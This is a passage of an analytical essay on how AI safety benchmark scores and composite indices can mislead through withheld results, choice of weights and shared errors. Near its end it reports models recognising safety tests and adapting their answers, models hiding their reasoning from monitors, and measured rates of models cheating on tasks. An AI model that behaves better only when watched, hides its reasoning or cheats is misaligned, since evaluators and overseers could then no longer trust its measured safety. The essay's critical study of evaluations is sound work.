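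Nobody has shown that developers do the same with safety leaderboards, but they could. A developer could pay Gray Swan to test several versions privately and release the one that did best. If Gray Swan then tests the released model again, as a tracker should, luck from the private tests wouldn't carry over to the public score, but gains from training the model to do well on similar scenarios might.

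### Evidence that reviewers saw and the public did not

In a few cases, an outsider has seen both a company's full evidence and the part it published. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had access to the internal version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used that version and agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

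The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. Those examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This shows that an omission can change how experts judge a safeguard, but not why Anthropic withheld the examples. A company may have security reasons for not describing gaps in its monitoring.

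Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions while it reviewed their work. They describe that work as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal report, so they could not have seen anything that Anthropic had also left out of that report.

METR had much wider access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This time Anthropic used its right to redact. In a companion assessment of how fast AI was accelerating the company's research, METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds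 that it could help other developers move faster.

Withheld evidence isn't always important. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) covered February and March and drew on information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that, apart from the cases it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The reviewers for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) saw an unredacted report and judged that it generally represented the evidence clearly.

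Statements like these help readers who can't see the evidence learn whether something important is missing, but those readers have to trust the reviewer's judgment of what is important. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on "opaque judgment". Cotra adds that companies rarely make standardised claims that an outsider could verify, and that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught a model to do well on alignment benchmarks. Publishing every result wouldn't solve that last problem, but it would let more people look for signs of it.

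### What registration would reveal

The antidepressant study and the Chatbot Arena study both relied on records that the companies being studied didn't control. The FDA had a list of trials, and the leaderboard had hosted the private tests. Safety testing has no general record of this kind. Evaluation Cards has a field for a link to a test's preregistration, a plan that the tester files before seeing results. In the audit by Reuel and colleagues, that field was empty for every benchmark, though some plans may exist elsewhere because the site relies on others to supply the links.

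A useful registry entry would list the model version, the benchmark, the judge, the number of attempts and the main metric. It would also state how many versions of the model the developer planned to test and whether those versions would have safeguards. Outsiders could then count the tests whose results were never published, see whether the developer had switched to a more flattering metric, and estimate how much choosing the best version had raised the score.

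Even a bare count would be informative. Suppose developers register 40 equally large refusal tests and publish 25 of them, with an average refusal rate of 95%. The 15 missing results could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the average for all 40 must be between

(25 × 95 + 15 × 0) / 40 ≈ 59%

and

(25 × 95 + 15 × 100) / 40 ≈ 97%.

The missing results are unlikely to be at either extreme, but a reader who saw how wide the range is would know not to treat the 95% as typical. Without a registry, the reader wouldn't know that the 15 tests existed. A registry entry doesn't need to include harmful requests or private test items, so developers could file one without helping attackers or spoiling the test.

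Registration would be easier to evade in AI than in medicine. A drug company can't secretly run a trial with hundreds of patients and then register it as new, but a developer can run a benchmark privately, look at the score and register the test the next day. Developers also test models continually during training, and registering every run would produce far more entries than anyone could read. A rule that covered only release candidates would be more practical, but developers would decide which models counted as release candidates.

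The most reliable records of unpublished results would come from whoever runs the test. A tracker's operator could publish how many versions each developer submitted, including those tested privately, even if it kept the individual scores confidential. For tests run on a developer's own computers, an auditor would need access to the logs.

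## What is lost when safety scores are averaged into one number

Even if testers published every result, a buyer comparing dozens of models would still want a summary. The operator of a composite index provides one, but has to decide which tests to include and how much weight to give each. Either decision can change the ranking even if the models stay the same.

Choosing the tests alone gives the makers of a combined score a lot of discretion. When Kaiyom and colleagues built HELM Safety from five benchmarks in 2024, they cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which testers had used only 12 on leading models. Even a pool of 12 benchmarks allows 792 different sets of five.

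Two current composite safety scores have nearly the same name but rate different things. The Artificial Analysis Safety Index rates models by how they answer requests. The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, rates companies, mostly by their policies and conduct.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Four of this index's five evaluations are Artificial Analysis's versions of public benchmarks: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is Artificial Analysis's own test of whether models still refuse when prompted with common jailbreak techniques.

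A model that refused everything would do perfectly on harmful requests, so the index also counts how often a model answers harmless requests about the same kinds of harm. It combines the two rates in a mean that gives refusals more weight. If this is an ordinary weighted average, the formula is

index = w × refusal rate on harmful requests + (1 − w) × compliance rate on harmless requests

with w above one half. The size of w matters a great deal. If it were two thirds, a model that refused every request would score 67 and a model that answered every request would score 33.

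The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as help with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, self-harm and the abuse of children. Artificial Analysis deliberately leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right answer is a matter of judgment. It also leaves out data privacy, where the right answer depends on context. The restriction is sensible because benchmarks and judges disagree most on debatable harms, but it means a high score is no evidence that a model protects personal data.

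The index also leaves out most of what agents do. Artificial Analysis introduces it by pointing to recent incidents in which models caused harm while persistently pursuing a goal. But the index measures refusals, and a model that refuses every request for a weapon could still delete another team's files to finish a task. Malicious use of software tools is listed for future versions.

Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models locally without any safety classifiers. The aim is to simulate a motivated attacker, who could download an open-weight model and run it that way. But for a company choosing between a proprietary and an open-weight model, part of the gap in scores may come from a classifier. Suppose a model refuses 85% of harmful requests on its own, and a classifier blocks 80% of those it would have answered. The same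 model would have a refusal rate of 85% as a download and 97% as a service. Artificial Analysis also charts the open-weight models separately, and comparisons within that chart don't have this problem.

### The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. In the Current Harms domain, four of the nine indicators are benchmark scores: HELM Safety, HELM's AIR benchmark, TrustLLM and a set of benchmarks from the Center for AI Safety. The other five cover watermarking, user privacy, protection against fine-tuning that removes safeguards, the handling of major incidents, and military use.

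Seven experts read the evidence on each company and grade the company from A to F in each domain. They choose their own weights, and no formula converts the benchmark scores into a grade. The institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so outsiders can't work out how much any reviewer relied on benchmarks.

We can still put limits on how much benchmarks influence the overall grade. The published grades are consistent with counting the six domains equally. If reviewers also gave the nine Current Harms indicators equal weight, benchmarks would account for 4/9 × 1/6, or about 7%, of the overall grade. If every reviewer based the Current Harms grade on benchmarks alone, the share would be one sixth, or about 17%. At 7%, raising a company from F to A on all the benchmark evidence would add about 0.3 to its overall score, which is less than the gap between Anthropic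 (2.66) and OpenAI (2.28).

Some of these indicators are already averages. HELM Safety combines five benchmarks, and CAIS's dashboard ranks models by their average score on six tests of high-risk behaviour, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. XSTest is one of HELM Safety's five benchmarks. With equal weights at every level, it would contribute 1/5 × 1/9 × 1/6 of a company's overall grade, or less than 0.4%. Its real influence is probably even smaller, because the Stanford AIMS Lab marks it as saturated, meaning that leading models score too highly for it to separate them.

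A company's overall rank can differ from its rank in the domain a reader cares about. Meta ranks fourth overall, ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but in Current Harms it has a D− while they each have a C−. The overall score also includes factors that have little to do with how a model behaves, such as whether the company answered the institute's survey or endorsed a public statement on superintelligence.

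Letter grades hide information too. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C, but its score of 2.28 is 0.02 below the boundary for a C+. Comparisons over time are also uncertain because the indicators have changed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) had seven indicators under Current Harms. Two have since been added, on incidents and military use, which reduced the benchmarks' share from 4/7 to 4/9. A company's grade in that domain could therefore have dropped without any change in its models' benchmark scores.

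Journalists have mostly been careful with these grades. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) explains that the grades don't certify how safely individual models perform, and recommends using the index to judge how vendors are governed rather than to rank products.

### How the weights can reverse a ranking

*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), one of the five parts of the Artificial Analysis index, is useful for seeing how weights matter because it reports two scores for each model. It pairs 500 harmful requests about weapons, political violence and crime with 500 harmless requests on similar topics. For each harmful request, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about what a dangerous answer would contain.

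Three AI judges answer those questions about each response, and the response's harm score is the share of questions to which at least two judges answer "yes". A model's risk score is its average harm score over all harmful requests. Its over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless requests it refuses. Lower is better for both scores.

| Model | Risk | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
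| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 |

These models are old, and the example only illustrates the arithmetic. Subtracting each score from 100 makes higher better, and averaging with weight w on the risk part gives

Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 85.91w + 78.2(1 − w)

o1: 78.31w + 94.8(1 − w)

Suppose the score on which Claude leads by 7.6 points has weight w, and the score on which o1 leads by 16.6 points has weight 1 − w. The two models' averages are equal when 7.6w = 16.6(1 − w), which gives w ≈ 0.69, and Claude leads only when w is higher than that. With equal weights, o1 leads by 86.6 to 82.1, but with w = 0.8, Claude leads by 84.4 to 81.6.

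The data don't determine the right weight for each score. One is an average degree of harm and the other is a share of refusals, so they aren't in the same units. Equal weighting treats a one-point rise in average harm as just as bad as refusing five more of the 500 harmless requests. A biology teacher and a government weapons expert could reasonably disagree about whether those are equally bad.

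The crossing point also depends on the data. *Fortress*, a leaderboard from the benchmark's creator, Scale AI, uses a larger set of prompts, some of them private. Claude scores 12.96 and 21.07 there, and o1 scores 19.38 and 5.05, so the crossing point is 0.71. With a weight of 0.70, an operator would rank Claude first using the paper's figures and o1 first using the leaderboard's.

Sampling error widens the range much further. The leaderboard reports margins of ±2.34 and ±2.85 on the two risk scores. If those are independent 95% intervals, the true gap in risk could be from about 2.7 to 10.1 points, and the crossing could be from 0.61 to 0.85. Scale AI avoids choosing a weight by ranking on risk alone and listing over-refusal beside it. This ranking is equivalent to setting w to 1, and it puts Claude above o1.

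Weighting every dimension equally is also a choice. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* describes an overall grade that does this, and the group's research covers topics ranging from political bias and the distortion of history to socially harmful requests. A reader who thinks helping with a harmful request is worse than showing political bias would want different weights.

Equal weights can also have very unequal effects, because a test on which all models score about the same hardly changes their order. Suppose a composite has five equally weighted, unrelated parts, and models' scores have a standard deviation of 1 point on four of them and 10 points on the fifth. The fifth part then accounts for 10²/(10² + 4 × 1²), or 96%, of the variance in composite scores. Stewart and colleagues found that HarmBench separates models much better than HELM Safety's other refusal tests do, so HELM Safety is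 at some risk of this problem.

### What an average hides

An average doesn't distinguish many small failures from a few severe ones. One model could get a FORTRESS risk score of 20 by giving 500 answers that each meet one of five criteria for harm, and another could get the same score by refusing 400 requests and meeting every criterion in 100 answers. The second model is probably far more useful to an attacker, and the first may be nearly harmless. Yu and colleagues found that most safety benchmarks score only pass or fail. Those benchmarks lose information about severity even before the scores are averaged.

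An average can also hide a large change in a small category. Of the 500 harmful requests in FORTRESS, 30 concern biology. If a model that had refused all 30 began to answer them as harmfully as possible, its overall risk score would rise by 6 points. If FORTRESS made up a fifth of a composite, the composite would move by about 1.2 points, which a reader could easily mistake for noise.

A model can have a high average safety score and still be weak in one category. Ubicloud, a cloud company, averaged five safety results for several models. Nemotron 3 Ultra averaged 93.55, although it scored 75.2 on one of the five and above 95 on the rest. Ubicloud points out that a buyer who looked only at familiar benchmarks would conclude that the leading open-weight models are about as safe as Claude.

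Broader tests have the same weakness. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models*, tested models in ten areas of safety and found averages from 52.4% to 86.2%, with strong results in established areas such as misinformation. A model that averages 86.2% over ten areas could in principle score 86.2% in each, or 95.8% in nine and zero in the tenth.

Some weaknesses appear only in a format that the composite doesn't test. For example, *A Safety Report* found that the safety scores of Qwen3-VL and Gemini 3 Pro fell to about 60% on one set of visual jailbreaks, a weakness that a composite made only of text tests would miss.

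#### Missing results

Gaps in the data can reverse a ranking even when one model is better on every test that both have taken.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Average of available scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 95 | 95 | 60 | 60 | 81 |
| B | 90 | 90 | 90 | – | – | 90 |

In this invented example, model B ranks first because nobody has run it on the two hard tests. Counting the missing scores as zero would give B an average of 54, but that is just as arbitrary as ignoring them. From the data, we know only that B's average across all five tests is between 54 and 94. An operator could compare the models on the three tests they share, where A leads by 5 points, or leave B out of the ranking until someone has run it on the other two.

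When a tracker has not tested every model on the same benchmarks, averaging each model's available results produces scores that are not directly comparable. Gray Swan avoids this problem by publishing its results separately for each benchmark, but a journalist who averaged them would reintroduce it.

### Other ways to combine scores

An operator who worries about hidden weaknesses can replace the ordinary (arithmetic) mean. The harmonic mean gives more influence to low scores:

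harmonic mean = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

A worst-case rule uses only the lowest score. The table applies all three rules, with equal weights, to the scores from Knight and colleagues, each subtracted from 100.

| Model | Low risk | Low over-refusal | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 78.3 | 94.8 | 86.6 | 85.8 | 78.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.9 | 78.2 | 82.1 | 81.9 | 78.2 |
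| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.7 | 98.6 | 66.2 | 50.2 | 33.7 |
| A model that refuses everything | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The harmonic mean lowers Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score by 16 points because one of its two scores is very low. It gives the useless model zero and barely changes the other two models' scores. Under the worst-case rule, o1's lead over Claude shrinks from 4.5 points to 0.1, even though Claude's lowest score comes from refusing harmless requests and o1's comes from helping with harmful ones.

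HiveTrace, which runs a leaderboard of filters for harmful content, uses the harmonic mean to combine the share of safe content that a filter lets through with the share of harmful content that it catches. It also uses the harmonic mean to combine results for related datasets, and states that the weakest dataset defines the group's score, so that easy datasets cannot hide a poor result.

A low score pulls the harmonic mean far below the ordinary average only if it is extremely low. For Nemotron 3 Ultra's five results in Ubicloud's test, the harmonic mean is 92.5, one point below the ordinary average and 17 points above the weakest result. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose scores run from 59 to 95, the harmonic mean is 75.7 and the ordinary average is 78.9. A buyer who needs to know about the 59 has to see the individual scores.

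A worst-case rule exposes a weakness that an average can hide, and it suits harms that an attacker can cause by exploiting a single weakness. FAR.AI's leaderboard, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, uses similar logic in pricing an attack that works in at least one domain.

A worst-case index scores a model by its lowest result, which is partly bad luck. On average, chance pulls the lowest result down further as the number of tests grows, so the index would penalise models for taking more tests. It also ignores improvement in every category except the weakest.

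### Errors that the parts share

Averaging does reduce some errors. If five scores each have an independent standard error of 3 points, their average has a standard error of 3/√5, or 1.3 points. But if the errors are correlated, the standard error of an average of k scores is

σ × √((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k)

where σ is the standard error of each score and ρ is the correlation between any two of the errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the average of five scores has a standard error of 2.3 points instead of 1.3. Even with an unlimited number of tests, it would never fall below 2.1.

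The errors that distort a ranking affect all the tests in a composite, but they affect some models more than others. A judge that favours one model's style can cause such errors, but two other causes are harder to fix by changing the scoring.

#### General capability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues calculated a general capability score for each of many models from its results on capability benchmarks, then compared these scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability, so a developer could present a routine gain in capability as progress on safety.

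Averaging makes this worse. Suppose capability explains 40% of the variation in each of five safety scores, and the other 60% is specific to each test and unrelated to the rest. In the average, the specific parts partly cancel and the capability part doesn't. Capability then explains

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6/5) ≈ 0.77

or 77% of the variation in the composite. With ten tests the share would be 87%.

Later evidence suggests that refusal scores are less closely linked to capability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* found that different refusal benchmarks produce unrelated rankings, which would be unlikely if capability drove them all. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) provides a more direct test. Further training cut the FORTRESS risk score of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning from 25.8 to 15.3, while its accuracy on a graduate-level science benchmark did not drop. Risk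 can therefore change a lot while capability stays about the same.

Capability and safety are still linked, however. Before that training, the same model's risk score was 56.4 with reasoning off and 25.8 with it on. Reasoning about a disguised request may help a model notice the danger. A buyer has no reason to object if capability makes a model behave more safely, but the correlation is a problem for someone who reads a rising index as evidence that safety research is succeeding, or that the next, more capable model will be safe in situations the tests don't cover.

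Artificial Analysis plots its Safety Index against its index of intelligence, which helps readers see whether the two are linked. A stricter check would estimate how well capability predicts the safety score and rank models by how far their scores exceed the prediction.

#### Recognising a test

A model may also behave better when it detects that someone is testing it. Let r be the share of test items that a model recognises as tests. If it fails at rate f₁ on those and at rate f₂ on the rest, the benchmark will report

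failure rate = r × f₁ + (1 − r) × f₂

Suppose a model never fails when it recognises a test item and fails 10% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 20% of the items, its reported failure rate is 8%. If its successor follows the same pattern but recognises 80%, the reported rate is 2%. The successor would look four times as safe even though its behaviour outside tests was the same. Adding more benchmarks wouldn't help if the models recognised their items just as often.

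OpenAI has found that its newer models increasingly recognize safety tests and adapt their answers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, a news summary that cites The Decoder. If recognition is rising from one model to the next, comparisons between old and new models are the most likely to be distorted. Correcting for this would require an estimate of r for each model on each benchmark in the composite, and evidence of how each model behaves when it doesn't recognize a test.

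One way to estimate r is to check the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but this method is becoming less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. A model could therefore recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

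Shared errors affect a composite score less when its evidence comes from different kinds of sources. The five parts of the Artificial Analysis index all depend on how models answer test requests, so a model's ability to recognise tests could affect all five. The Future of Life Institute's index is less exposed because it includes developers' records on incidents and whistleblowing, which a model can't change by recognising a test.

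### The defence of composites

Readers who get no summary will make their own, usually a worse one. The Artificial Analysis index lists 56 models and has five evaluations, so a full table would have 280 scores. A buyer given that table might rely on one familiar column, such as the refusal rate.

In *RefusalBench*, a test with biology requests, nine models refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous requests, but their refusal rates for harmless requests ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. RefusalBench also reports a composite called Youden's J, which is the refusal rate for dangerous requests minus the rate for harmless ones. From the published ranges, J must be at least 0.92 for Grok and at most 0.09 for Kimi. For a biologist choosing a research assistant, this composite is much more informative than the refusal rate for dangerous requests alone.

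A composite with public weights also makes its operator's priorities explicit. Artificial Analysis (2026) lists every weight in version 5 of its Intelligence Index, which measures capability. Coding, for example, counts for 25%, with 15 points from one benchmark and 10 from another. A reader who cares only about coding can combine those two scores in the same 60 to 40 ratio or choose a different one.

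Readers also need the version number, as the same index shows. Version 5 added two benchmarks, upgraded three and removed three, and the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model widened from 3 points to 12. Anyone who compared a version 4 score with a version 5 score could mistake a change in the tests for a change in the models.

Operators can also report how the ranking depends on the weights, though sometimes it doesn't. In the first stage of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning's training, the risk score fell from 25.8 to 20.8 without any increase in refusals, which is an improvement at any weight. After the later stages, risk had fallen by 10.5 points in total, but over-refusal had risen by 4.5 points, from 8.0% to 12.5%. A composite of the two would therefore improve only if risk had a weight above 0.30.

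Scale AI had an interest in that result. It created FORTRESS, and its red team, a listed author of the benchmark, also built the training data. Scores on a test from a different source would be better evidence that the model had become safer in general.

Scale AI's leaderboard has a table of 26 older models with both scores, which makes it possible to see how much depends on the weights. For 18 of the 26, some other model did better on both risk and over-refusal. Those 18 could not come first at any weight, or under any of the three aggregation rules. Among the others, the leader under a weighted arithmetic mean changes as follows:

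| Weight on risk | Model in first place |
|---|---|
| Above 0.82 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| 0.52 to 0.82 | o3 |
| 0.33 to 0.52 | Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) |
| 0.04 to 0.33 | Claude 4 Opus (thinking) |

A buyer who disagrees with the operator about how much over-refusal matters can find the row that matches their view. The boundaries between rows are approximate, because the risk scores of o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet differ by only 2 points and each score has a margin of error of about 2.7. The table still narrows 26 models to four for almost any reader. A single published ranking could do that only by imposing the operator's weights.

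## How to judge a particular aggregated safety claim

A reader usually needs to judge one claim, such as "model A is safer than model B", and doesn't need to know how reliable safety scores are in general. Medical reviewers face a similar task when they decide how far to trust a pooled result. They have separate tools for rating the evidence, the review that collected it and the risk that results are missing.

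### How medicine rates evidence

Cochrane recommends a method called GRADE for rating a body of evidence. Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012), in *From the Trenches*, describe how it works. Raters take one outcome at a time, such as deaths or length of hospital stay, and place the evidence on it at one of four levels: high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Evidence from observational studies, in which researchers don't control who gets the treatment, starts at low. Raters can then lower the level for five reasons:

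- Risk of bias: flaws in the studies could have pushed the results in one direction.
- Inconsistency: studies of the same question got different results.
- Indirectness: the studies measured something other than what the reader wants to know, or studied different patients.
- Imprecision: the studies were too small to settle whether the effect is large enough to matter.
- Publication bias: studies with unwelcome results are probably missing.

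Raters lower the rating by one level for a serious problem and by two for a very serious one. They can also raise it, for example when an effect is very large. GRADE doesn't average the outcomes. *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* explains that the experts who write treatment guidelines later weigh the outcomes against each other in a separate process.

ROBIS is a tool for judging the review itself. Whiting, Savović and colleagues (2016) point out in *ROBIS* that a review of weak studies can still be good if it takes their weaknesses into account. Assessors can first check whether the review's question matches their own. They then look for problems in the rules for including studies, the search for them, the data collection, and the way the reviewers combined the results. Finally, they rate the overall risk of bias as low, high or unclear. AMSTAR 2 is another checklist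 for reviews, with a broader focus on quality.

ROB-ME deals with missing results. According to *Investigation of Risk Of Bias due to Unreported and SelecTively included results*, assessors first look for results that researchers probably obtained but didn't report, for instance by comparing a trial's plan with its publications. They then judge whether the unreported results are likely to bias the pooled estimate, and finally whether whole studies may be missing.

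A version called ROB-MEN covers reviews that compare many treatments at once, so of these tools it comes closest to fitting a leaderboard. Assessors go through every pair of treatments and record either that they detected no bias or which treatment the missing evidence probably favours (Chiocchia, Holloway and Salanti, 2023, *Semi-automated assessment of the risk of bias due to missing evidence*).

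### How well raters agree

Hartling's team had two experienced reviewers independently apply GRADE to each of three reviews. The table gives kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, except where the team could calculate only a percentage.

| Review | Overall certainty | Consistency | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bronchiolitis in children | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| Torn shoulder tendons | 58% agreement | 0.37 | 0.19 |
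| Pain after hip fracture | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.21 |

Raters agreed poorly on precision throughout, partly because they needed to know the smallest difference that would matter to a patient, and for many outcomes nobody had set that threshold. Readers of safety scores can avoid this problem by deciding, before they look at the ranking, how big a gap would change their choice.

Other teams have agreed more closely. *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice* reports an average kappa of 0.92 for AMSTAR 2 and 0.75 for GRADE, although the GRADE figure ranged from 0.5 to 1 across pairs of reviewers.

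When two reviewers tried out a draft of ROBIS on eight reviews, they gave the same rating in 26 of 40 cases. One chose "high" and the other "low" in only four cases. They agreed on 18 of 20 ratings for Cochrane reviews but only 8 of 20 for the others. Whiting and colleagues suggest that this may be because Cochrane reviews describe their methods in more detail. Raters of AI safety claims would probably disagree often, because most published scores come with little detail.

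### Five questions to ask in order

GRADE's starting levels have a rough equivalent for AI. A comparison of two models can start at high if one party ran both on the same items with the same judge, because little then differs except the model. It can start at low if the results come from different parties. The reader then works through five questions and lowers the level for each serious problem.

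| Question | Medical counterpart |
|---|---|
| Can a reader trace the number to a test run? | Data collection (ROBIS) |
| Is the metric the same across rows? | Risk of bias (GRADE) |
| Who is missing? | Publication bias (GRADE), ROB-ME |
| Is the gap larger than the error? | Imprecision and inconsistency (GRADE) |
| Does the test bear on the property claimed? | Indirectness (GRADE), relevance (ROBIS) |

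The order of the questions matters because a failure on an early one can make the later ones pointless. For example, if two scores measure different things, a confidence interval won't help compare them.

To trace a number, a reader needs to know who ran the test, on which version of the model and with what settings. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends that evaluators report the configuration they tested and the uncertainty in the result, but withhold details that would help someone misuse a model. A private test can therefore still count as traceable if an independent party has checked the runs.

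Evaluators can use the same metric for every model without always using the same prompts. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) advises evaluators always to score answers by the same criteria, but allows them to adapt prompts to each model when they want to find the most it can do. A tester looking for the worst a model will do could likewise tailor attacks to each model, as long as the search is equally thorough for every model.

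An aggregate may leave out models that nobody has tested as well as results that somebody has withheld. As with ROB-MEN, it helps to ask which model benefits from the gap. If one developer chose which of its own results to publish and an outsider tested its rival, the missing results probably favour the first developer.

The error in a gap between scores includes chance, the judge's mistakes and any disagreement between testers. NIST applied a more refined method to 22 models on three capability benchmarks and found that it often measures the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. A reader without item-by-item results will usually have to use the simpler formulas.

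How directly a test bears on the property depends on the claim. Hartling's team treated pain as a main outcome in the hip review, but in the shoulder review as a stand-in for how well patients could use the joint. A refusal rate is direct evidence of how often a model refuses requests, but only indirect evidence of how much harm it will do. Uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with AI than without it, are more direct evidence about misuse. NIST published draft guidance on these studies in November, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and is taking comments until 22 February. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's term for AI.

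### BenchRisk and the NIST draft

Two existing instruments cover parts of this list. BenchRisk, from McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, rates benchmarks by how well they guard against 57 ways of misleading a user. Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1 and starts with a likelihood of 1, and the risk is

risk = severity × likelihood

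A benchmark earns points for precautions that reduce the severity or likelihood of a problem. For example, developers might rerun a test until they get a good score, a problem with a severity of 0.8. AILuminate restricts on-demand testing, and BenchRisk's experts estimate that this cuts the likelihood from 1 to 0.3. The risk, which is severity times likelihood, falls from 0.8 to 0.24, so the benchmark earns 0.56 points.

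McGregor and colleagues scored 26 benchmarks from 0 to 100 on five dimensions: longevity, correctness, comprehensiveness, consistency and intelligibility. These four test safety or bias:

| Benchmark | Mean score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 74 | 51 (comprehensiveness) |
| BBQ | 49 | 0 (longevity) |
| AIR-Bench | 34 | 4 (longevity) |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 30 | 5 (longevity) |

BenchRisk's team includes people who worked on AILuminate and BBQ, and its severities and reductions are expert estimates. When five team members separately scored BBQ, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 precautions, with a kappa of 0.53. BenchRisk is most useful for deciding whether a benchmark is worth relying on. Readers can't use it to check whether someone copied a particular score correctly or to find out which results are missing.

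BenchRisk's own scores have lost some of their meaning in a copy. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BenchRisk* page describes the 26 benchmarks as AI models, lists them under codes instead of names, and gives the top one a score of 0.706. That is almost certainly AILuminate, whose mean in the original is 74. The page has seven columns of data where BenchRisk has five dimensions, and the lower figure appears if someone treats the mean and the minimum as two more dimensions:

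(75 + 77 + 51 + 81 + 86 + 74 + 51) / 7 ≈ 70.7

A reader who tried to trace 0.706 to a test of an AI model would find that there was no such test.

NIST's AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, is guidance for people who run tests. Its three parts cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST released it as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026, and the International Network's guidance in July still linked to that version.

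Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses the draft's practices, including quantifying uncertainty, considering the release of item-by-item results and qualifying claims. A tester who followed them would make four of the five questions much easier to answer. The exception is the question of who is missing, because reporting one test well doesn't reveal the tests that nobody reported. The draft concentrates on capabilities, although NIST notes that many of its practices apply to other properties.

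The Princeton researchers want NIST to add more on reliability and on the severity of failures. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time may always fail on the same tasks, in which case a company can avoid giving it those tasks, or it may fail unpredictably. Its average score is the same in both cases.

### Verdicts on four kinds of claim

#### A gap between two models on one tracker

In Gray Swan's cheating test, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Confidence in a comparison starts at high because one company ran every model on the same scenarios. The verdict then depends on whether the gap between the models is larger than the measurement error.

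The gap between Astra and Grok is far larger than any plausible error, so the evidence that Astra cheats less on these scenarios is still rated high. The gap between Fable and Neon is 3.9 points. With 125 runs each, the minimum in this test, the standard error of that gap is about 3 points, so the evidence for their ranking is rated low.

Astra and Neon fall in between. In 125 runs, their rates correspond to 1 case of cheating for Astra and 10 for Neon. If Neon cheated once in each of ten scenarios, a gap this large would occur by chance in only about one in a hundred comparisons. But Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. If Neon cheated in all five repeats of two scenarios and never in the others, the comparison is two scenarios against one, and that difference could easily be luck. A rating of moderate is fair until someone shows how the cheating was spread across scenarios.

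More runs make it easier to tell models apart, but even hundreds can be too few when their rates are close. The UK AI Security Institute's cheating test had 475 runs per model, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of them (14.1%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 60 (12.6%). That gap of 1.5 percentage points has a standard error of 2.2, so the test can't show which of the two tries to cheat more often. It can distinguish GPT-5.4 from Claude Mythos Preview, whose rate of 7.8% is about three standard errors lower if the runs are independent. UK AISI describes these rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cheating. If it misses more from one model than from another, the true gap will differ from the measured one.

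Claims often go beyond the scenarios tested. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) extends Gray Swan's findings to higher-stakes settings in its headline. That may be true, but the test didn't measure it, so the evidence for the broader claim should be rated at least one level lower for indirectness. Results from high-stakes tasks for the same models could restore the rating.

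#### Two attack success rates from different papers

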